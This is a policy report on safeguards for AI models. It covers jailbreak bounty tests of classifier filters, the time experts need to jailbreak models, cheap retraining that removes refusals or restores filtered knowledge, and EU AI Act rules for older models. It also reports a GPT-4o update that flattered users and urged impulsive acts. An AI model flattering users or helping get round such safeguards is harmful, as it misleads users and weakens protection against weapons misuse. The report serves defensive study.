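The paper's two main results come from different systems. In the first test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody had submitted a method that answered all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's app, so it could not have been sold.

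The second system was meant to be practical and covered only chemical weapons. It protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic was already selling without such filters, so it was a true retrofit. The researchers tested the system with kinds of automated attack that were not included in the filters' training.

| Measure | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | under 5% |
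| Refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations | – | up 0.38 percentage points |
| Computing needed to run the model | – | up 23.7% |

The extra refusals affect about 19 in 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 per cent. The rate rises as a filter covers more subjects. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider list of weapons from the first test, it wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

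#### The 2026 filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers eventually beat filters of this kind, finding four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours' work each. Anthropic's new design judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. It also needs much less computing power, because the full-sized filter checks only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of exchanges. A simple calculation called a probe selects these, using numbers that the main model already produces as it writes.

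Anthropic tried this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, about two months after releasing the model. The table compares it with the earlier filters. In the table, a "serious weakness" is one that let an attacker get usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Measure | Earlier filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 198,000 |
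| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is the most impressive result. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction relative to an expensive interim design, and the reduction is still nearly 30-fold relative to the earlier filters. If those filters added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 system did, the new ones add less than one per cent. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's summary implies. The summary compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the earlier filters refused only 0.073 per cent in the paper's own tests.

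The evidence that the new filters are harder to beat is weaker. At the old rate, testers would have found on average between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but a rough calculation suggests that they would have found one or none about one time in nine by luck. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because testers in the same bounty programme had also found none in an intermediate version before experts outside the programme found some.

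### How long experts need

Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The useful measure of a safeguard is therefore how much work a jailbreak takes. The table adds two later results, from The Decoder and the security website Penligent.

| System | Type of request | Experts' time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
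| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber attack | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026), before release | Cyber attack | Hours, in some rounds of testing |

The earlier tests concern biology and the later ones cyber attack, so these figures do not form a single trend. Each row is also a different model, so the figures do not show a model improving after a retrofit. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI reported its jailbreak, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

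Protection also varies by subject and developer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The testers broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but could not break those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's because OpenAI says it dealt with the attacks that AISI reported before release, though AISI expected testers to find more like them.

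New AI models may be poorly protected, unlike new British cars since the late 1990s. AISI found that differences in models' capability accounted for only about ten per cent of the differences in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The effort the developer had put into a model's defences mattered most. This suggests that retrofits could protect an old model as well as a new one if its provider did the work.

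### Further safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They can continue this training after release. But it adjusts the same weights that produce all the model's other answers, so the model may also change in ways nobody intended.

Safety training alone has been a fairly weak defence. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their human testers' attacks against several versions of the same system. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with ordinary safety training. Adding a filter on requests cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding a second on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent. The testers had designed these attacks to beat filters, so the sample may understate what training contributes.

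Newer training makes models better at refusing jailbreak attempts. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI applied the new training to Astra and used the older GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline.

A provider cannot retrain a dated version without breaking its promise to keep that version the same. Retraining is easier in a consumer app, where nobody has been promised a fixed model. According to Willison (2025), ChatGPT's own version of GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025. Businesses on dated versions usually get better safety training only when they switch to a new model, which is more like buying a new car than having an old one repaired.

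Once a provider has retrained a hosted model, the change should last because users cannot access the weights. The main exception is when a provider lets customers fine-tune its models, which AISI says may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. AISI also finds that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained-in refusals from open-weight models.

#### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-known example of retraining that went wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

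OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes Sam Altman as saying on 29 April that the reversal was complete for free users. Goldman (2025) reports that OpenAI announced on 30 April that it had finished. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

A safety update could go wrong in the same way as this general update. Willison explains that OpenAI goes back to the base model, which has not yet learned to behave as an assistant, and trains it again on a broad set of ideal responses. It does not make a small correction to the model already in use. The model's manner can therefore change along with whatever OpenAI meant to fix.

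### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove the dangerous knowledge that filters and refusals leave in a model. They train the model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as the production of a particular toxin, while also training it to keep its other abilities. If this worked completely, someone who got past the model's refusals would still get nothing useful from it on that subject.

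A fact is not stored in one place in a model's weights, so a developer cannot simply delete it. Training may only stop the model from using the fact, without removing it. In published experiments, researchers have often recovered supposedly removed knowledge with a little further training. Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge, so removing what a model has learned about how a virus spreads will make it less helpful to someone developing a vaccine.

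The risk that unlearned knowledge can be recovered matters less for a hosted model, because ordinary users cannot retrain it. Even so, unlearning does not seem to be a standard repair for commercial models. OpenAI describes Astra's protection as a combination of trained refusals, filters, and work to detect and disrupt misuse afterwards. Anthropic describes similar defences on Fable 5, and neither company mentions unlearning. For open-weight models, AISI sees early promise in keeping harmful material out of the training data.

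### Which old models received new safeguards

Providers announce new safeguards prominently but rarely list which model versions have them. The available evidence suggests that they mostly add safeguards to their newest models and leave older ones unchanged.

| Safeguard | Models that had it | Older models with no clear sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber filters | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5; Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 |
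| OpenAI's safeguards for high-risk models, in its Instant series | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| OpenAI's newer refusal training | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first row is partly a deduction. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says the filters apply to Opus and Sonnet models, which excludes the cheaper Haiku, but does not give version numbers. Security professionals can apply for an exemption if the filters block their legitimate work. Until October 2026 Anthropic offered exemptions for the four models in the table, so those four presumably had filters. It offered none for Opus 4.5, which was also still on sale. Opus 4.5 may have had a filter for which Anthropic saw no need to offer exemptions, but it seems more likely that it had no filter. Anthropic does not appear to have said.

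The second row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first model in its series that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cyber security and in biology and chemistry, with corresponding safeguards. The previous model in the series evidently launched without those safeguards, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced adding them later.

Both companies match safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable of cyber attack than Mythos 5. This is a sensible way to prevent the most serious harms, because a model that cannot find new software flaws does not need a strong filter to stop it from doing so. But it also means that neither company has to add new safeguards to an old model unless somebody discovers that the model is more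 dangerous than its developer thought.

### Where retrofits fall short

The three methods have different weaknesses.

| Retrofit | Does it leave the model's weights alone? | Does dangerous knowledge stay in the model? | Can somebody who has the weights undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not running it |
| Further safety training | No | Yes | Yes, cheaply |
| Unlearning | No | Often | Often |

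A filter covers only the subjects its makers chose. Anthropic's filters for weapons and cyber attack don't block ordinary fraud, which an old model may be good enough to help with. AISI found that, even within a protected subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Safeguards can also depend on where a customer buys the model. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated safety flags in October 2026.

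Filters that run alongside a model have improved more since 2025 than any other retrofitted safeguard. But nobody can make the user of a downloaded model run one, so filters are no help with the models that providers cannot retire.

When AISI's experts get past a model's safeguards, its answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Other attacks reduce accuracy more. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent and 32.3 per cent respectively. A filter can thus make a successful attack less useful to the attacker, though the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

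The new filters need little computing power, but somebody still has to build and maintain them. A probe depends on the internal workings of one model, so each old version would need its own. The separate filter is easier to reuse. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters guarding different Claude models, reasoning that the strength of the filter matters more than the model behind it. The provider still has to test the filter and model together and respond when somebody breaks the protection. If a version has few users and only months before retirement, switching it off early will often be cheaper than protecting it properly.

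**Changed behaviour.** Refusals affect some customers far more than others, which an average refusal rate does not show. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' mistakes were more noticeable in questions about chemistry. An insurer sorting letters would probably never see one, but a company that sells laboratory supplies might see many. Exemptions help, although Anthropic expects to reject some applicants who qualify and says approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

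### One repair for every user

In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a model it had just released. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June with unusually strict cyber filters. Amazon researchers found a way past them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the American government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

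Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The new filter also caused more false alarms during routine programming.

The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a new one. Anthropic also found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the bypass was minor, but the findings also imply that repairing only the newest model does little to restrict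 an ability that older models share.

This was still a far better way to distribute a repair than a car recall. After nearly two years, about half of the eligible Hyundais and Kias still on the road had their free update, whereas everyone who used Fable 5 after 1 July had the new filter. The filter also didn't need users' consent, which is especially valuable against misuse because the people it is meant to stop would never have volunteered for it.

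A provider can also loosen an added safeguard that proves too strict. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology filter so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests. Hyundai and Kia could not fix the weaknesses in their software so easily, and had to ask owners to come back for a metal shield.

The same power lets a provider make a model worse without telling anyone. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that detected requests about developing advanced AI and made the model's help with them less effective, without notifying the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" when people found this in the model's documentation. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to the secrecy and also argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

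That safeguard was there from the start, but a provider could add a similar one to an old model just as quietly. A business using a dated version might notice only that its results had become worse. It could not tell whether the cause was a safeguard, a fault or its own prompt, and it could ask only the provider.

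## Safeguards built into AI models during training

The closest AI equivalent to a factory-fitted immobiliser would be a safeguard in the model's weights, because filters placed around a model are not copied with them. Developers can try to build one in by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, teaching safe behaviour from the start, or training the model to resist later tampering. Leaving material out has worked best so far. Undoing it usually takes much more effort than undoing a retrofitted safeguard, but someone with the right data could probably still do so for less than $100.

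### How filtering works

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it practises predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. If the collection contains nothing about making a virus more infectious, the model should have no such knowledge for an attacker to bring out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They designed a filter with three stages:

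1. A language model drew up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents passed and stayed in the collection.
3. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, read the remaining documents and put the harmless ones back.

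For most of pretraining, the researchers skipped the third stage and removed every document the word list caught, about one in 12 of the total. They tried both approaches in the final part of training. The word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 5 per cent. The classifier added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. The models did no better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology when they could not compare the possible answers. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering was slightly less effective than circuit breaking, a retrofit that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

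### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering's main advantage was that it was harder to undo. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the safeguards added afterwards. Retraining on Wikipedia articles, which had nothing to do with weapons, quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapts an open-weight model to summarise contracts would therefore probably keep the benefit of filtering, but might lose that of circuit breaking without noticing.

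Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for ten thousand steps of retraining costs about $50, and conclude that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of retraining is small, but think good data would be harder to get. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data might be harder still to assemble. But only one person has to retrain the model, because that person can then publish it for everyone.

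Filtering also failed when the dangerous information was in the prompt. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the summary. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore look up what its training left out. The person using it could do the same search, so the model's help might add little unless the hard part was understanding the results.

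Anthropic has tried filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on other tests. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because guessing alone would score 25 per cent:

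(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The researchers also did not test whether retraining would restore that knowledge. The classifier that was best at spotting harmful text in artificial examples made the filter worse when they added it as a second check on real documents, and the model's score on the weapons questions even rose slightly.

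### Does filtering work better in larger models?

In three studies from 2026, filtering left a wider gap in larger or better-trained models, but the studies differ on how hard that gap is to close.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, which did less damage to the model's grasp of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents only made it as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

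A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has never studied. The models trained without medical words learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model. Those trained without medical documents learned badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Retraining on the missing proteins reversed almost all of this effect. Retraining cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

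Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation for why filtered knowledge comes back so easily. They trained a chess model only on games in which nobody was in check. When it met a check for the first time, its top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all kinds of games. The restricted model was much worse at telling which replies were legal, but it had learned a good deal about responding to check without seeing an example.

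They found something similar with the programming language Rust. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on three per cent of the usual amount of Rust, correctly predicted 52 per cent of Rust terms, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. Retraining closed half that gap with about a fiftieth of the text the unfiltered model needed to reach the same level. The better a model was at everything else, the less text it needed to catch up.

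Filtering therefore seems more to delay an ability than to prevent it. The protection is also fixed at release, while computing gets cheaper and attackers learn better methods, much as thieves eventually learned to defeat factory-fitted immobilisers.

### Built-in and added protection compared

Several studies measure built-in and added safeguards by how much retraining it takes to undo them. One of them, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), also tests a way to strengthen a filter. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them after every 50 steps of ordinary training for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried the more obvious approach of adding documents full of false biology, but found that this often raised the model's score on hazardous questions.

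In the table, a figure of 10 means that undoing the built-in protection took ten times as much retraining as undoing the added one.

| Study | Missing ability | Added protection | Built-in protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Circuit breaking | Filtering documents | over 10 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Unlearning | Filtering documents | 1.5 |
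| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Unlearning | Filtering words | 13 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Unlearning, on a filtered model | Filtering plus reverse training | 14 |
| Marosi and Antal | Replying to check in chess | Removal after learning | Never taught | 5 to 20 |
| Marosi and Antal | Matching verbs to subjects in English | Removal after learning | Never taught | 0.8 to 2.7 |

Built-in protection lasted longer in nearly every comparison, but its advantage varies widely. The last row is the least favourable, partly because the researchers could not fully remove the grammar skill from a model that had already learned it. The medical and biological comparisons are closer to the real problem, and even there the ratio for filtering whole documents ranges from 1.5 to more than 10.

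The ratios also don't show how little retraining some of these attacks took. In the largest model Glarou and Jaggi trained, with about a billion parameters, undoing ordinary filtering took 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Reverse training raised that to 2.09 million tokens, or about 20 novels. This is a large relative improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

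These figures may exaggerate how quickly medical knowledge returned. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and a model can improve at that partly by learning the papers' style. After a longer attack, the model with reverse training still did worse on medical questions than the one with ordinary filtering.

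#### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering is a drawback when some of a developer's customers, such as vaccine laboratories, need the missing knowledge. Training a second model for them would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) directed what a model learned about virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into four small add-on modules, one for each subject. Switching off a module removed most of the model's knowledge of that subject, and retraining on about half a million tokens restored it no more easily than in a filtered model. A provider could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories, or delete it before publishing the weights.

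*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that also works well when some dangerous documents have the wrong label, though it needs extra computing. This tolerance for errors could be valuable because nobody can label hundreds of millions of documents perfectly.

### Teaching safe behaviour from the start

Developers normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it has already learned from whatever was in the data. Safety pretraining moves some of this teaching into the pretraining text. The developer rewrites moderately unsafe documents to make them safe and add context, and turns the most harmful ones into example conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The developer can also tag harmful passages so that the model learns to recognise them and its operator can later steer it away from similar text.

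Early results suggest that lessons learned during pretraining last longer than those learned afterwards. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers retrained a model on harmless school maths problems and then tried to get it to do harmful things. Their attacks succeeded about 8 per cent of the time if the model had learned the tags during pretraining, and significantly more often if it had learned them afterwards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the middle of pretraining was the best time to introduce the safety material for normal use, but that starting at the beginning was better for a special method of generating text that uses the tags.

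Safety pretraining has drawbacks. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that had received the same safety training after pretraining. The one that had also undergone safety pretraining remained safer after further fine-tuning, but its general abilities were substantially worse. Repeating the process for every new model would also be extremely expensive.

A more serious problem is that safety pretraining may not withstand deliberate attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from the same safety-pretraining project did not consistently resist hostile retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. The method seems more useful for preventing accidental damage by an operator than for stopping a fraudster.

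O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because knowledge and behaviour come from different places in the data. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them will not learn it. A model's tendency to comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular fact, so removing documents does not eliminate it. The explanation is plausible and fits their results, but they present it as a hypothesis.

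Pretraining can affect behaviour, however. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions, fell from 45 to 9 per cent. The usual training after pretraining reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

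### Training models to resist tampering

A third approach makes the safeguard hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early method. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less successful. The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 attacks in each subject, most of them 500 steps long. They reported progress over earlier safeguards, which most of the attacks defeated. But TAR was less reliable against methods that retrain only a small part of the model, and against some training speeds that the simulations had not covered.

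TAR and its successors have done badly in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that no longer works well is of little use to a criminal. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful), every model's worst score was 0.74 or higher.

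Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work on tamper resistance. Inventors often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but outside testers had confirmed several hundred at most. An inventor can hardly anticipate every attack, so a claim of tamper resistance means little until someone with no stake in the method has tried to break it.

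Newer methods have not yet solved the problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents one that slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. An attacker can still make progress by training faster or for longer. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current safeguards typically fail when people tamper with a model.

Filtering is closer to a factory-fitted immobiliser than these methods are. It can stop someone who downloads a model and simply asks it for help with a weapon, and it makes retraining harder for people who lack data and skill. It is unlikely to stop a capable group determined to restore the missing knowledge.

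### What filtering leaves unprotected

Filtering does nothing for models that developers have already released, just as fitting immobilisers only to new cars does nothing for cars already on the road.

Filtering training data works better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more infectious without losing much that most users want. Removing everything that might help somebody write malicious software would probably also remove much of what the model needs for ordinary programming. Fraud is even harder to filter out, because a model that can write a convincing letter from a grandchild can also write one for a fraudster posing as a grandchild.

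*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. The chess results suggest that they can, at least in part, when the missing skill resembles the skills that remain. Working out a recipe for a particular toxin from the remaining data is probably much harder than working out how to respond to check.

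Filtering training data also does not stop hijacking, because a model needs no dangerous knowledge to follow a stranger's instruction. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of their training data and separately trained them to resist prompt injection, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

A business may accidentally weaken this trained resistance when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents. Safety pretraining might help, because its effects seem to survive harmless retraining. But the tests so far have mostly concerned harmful requests, and nobody seems to have shown that resistance to prompt injection survives too.

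### Which released models use filtering

OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes the gpt-oss models, states that the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. If GPT-4o had those filters in 2024, at least one older hosted model already had some built-in protection. OpenAI's *gpt 5* is less specific, and mentions classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content".

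Other large developers have reported filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements by several of them, including Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the filtering was.

Some developers of biological models try to make them safer by leaving viral data out of training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 on unfiltered data for comparison,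 so it is unclear how much of the filter's effect they undid.

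## European rules for AI models already on the market

Britain required immobilisers in new cars and waited for old cars to wear out, while West Germany gave owners of existing cars a year to fit a lock. The European Union's 2024 AI Act takes both approaches. Companies must bring old general-purpose models up to the legal standard by a fixed date, but many old AI products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting that standard.

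### Deadlines for old models and systems

The Act separates models from AI systems, the finished products that companies build around them. A recruitment tool is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company. Article 111 contains the rules for products already on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, amended it in July 2026. The table summarises the amended text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

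| Product | Old if on the market before | Rule for old products |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark the output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
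| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Either of the two dates above | Comply by 2 August 2030 |

The omnibus kept the deadline for general-purpose models but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products, and it makes more systems exempt. A recruitment tool launched in June 2027, which would have counted as new under the original timetable, now counts as old.

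The exemption covers a design as well as the copies already sold. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system, it can keep selling others of the same type without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. European car rules were stricter. After October 1998, a manufacturer could not keep building cars without immobilisers, even if it had sold the same model before. The number of unprotected cars in Britain could therefore only fall, whereas the number of exempt AI systems can keep growing.

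The exemption for systems already on the market gives companies a reason to launch products just before the deadline. It may also discourage them from improving old ones, since a significant change ends the exemption even if it makes the system safer.

Some bans apply to AI systems of any age. From 2 December 2026, for example, nobody may use an AI system to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

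### What the law requires of general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a safeguard against misuse or hijacking. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply the documentation.

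The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft of the weights, even if the models have an open-source licence. But the provider of any other old open-weight model can comply fully in August 2027 even if the model never refuses a request.

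The Commission has also said that providers of old models need not always retrain them or make them unlearn material, for example where information about the training data no longer exists. This concession seems mainly to concern copyright, because providers who rely on it must justify doing so in their copyright policy and training summary. It probably does not excuse them from dealing with a serious safety risk.

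The deadline will come too late to matter much for hosted models. Of the 15 versions whose retirement dates are given earlier in this report, 12 were on sale before 2 August 2025, and providers will have withdrawn all 12 from general service by mid-January 2027. A typical version lasts 16 months, which is shorter than the two-year allowance.

Some newer versions may also qualify for the allowance. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, including versions the provider creates after the first goes on sale. Read literally, this gives a version released in 2026 until August 2027 to comply if it comes from the same pretraining run as a model sold in Europe before August 2025. Customers often can't check this, because providers do not always disclose which versions share a pretraining run.

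### When an altered model counts as new

A different test applies when another firm alters a model. The Commission regards that firm as the provider of a new model only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is:

computation used for the alteration > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure should use 10²⁵ calculations in its place for a model with systemic risk, and 10²³ for any other.

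The European Commission accepts that few alterations currently reach this level. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing compared with training a leading model, so it falls far below that level. The rule of thumb therefore does not cover the alteration that matters most for misuse.

The European Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly increases systemic risk, because its guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative". However, its *General FAQ* presents the figure as the only test. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

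#### An example

Suppose a company called Alder releases an open-weight model in Europe in June 2025 and keeps it on sale unchanged. Training it took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the law presumes systemic risk. In March 2027 another firm, Birch, starts selling an altered copy. (The companies and figures are invented.)

Alder has until 2 August 2027 to produce its documentation, copyright policy and training summary, notify the Commission, and start assessing and reducing the model's risks. Leaving the model unchanged does not exempt Alder from these duties, although it would for a high-risk system.

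Birch's duties depend on what it did to its copy. The one-third threshold is 10²⁵ calculations.

| Birch's alteration | Calculations | Duties as the provider of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to summarise contracts | 10²¹ | None |
| Removes its refusals | 10²⁰ | Probably none |
| Trains it much further to improve its abilities | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | All the duties for systemic risk, from the first day of sale |

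In the last case, Birch only has to document its own changes. But Birch must comply five months before Alder, because Birch's model is new and Alder's is old.

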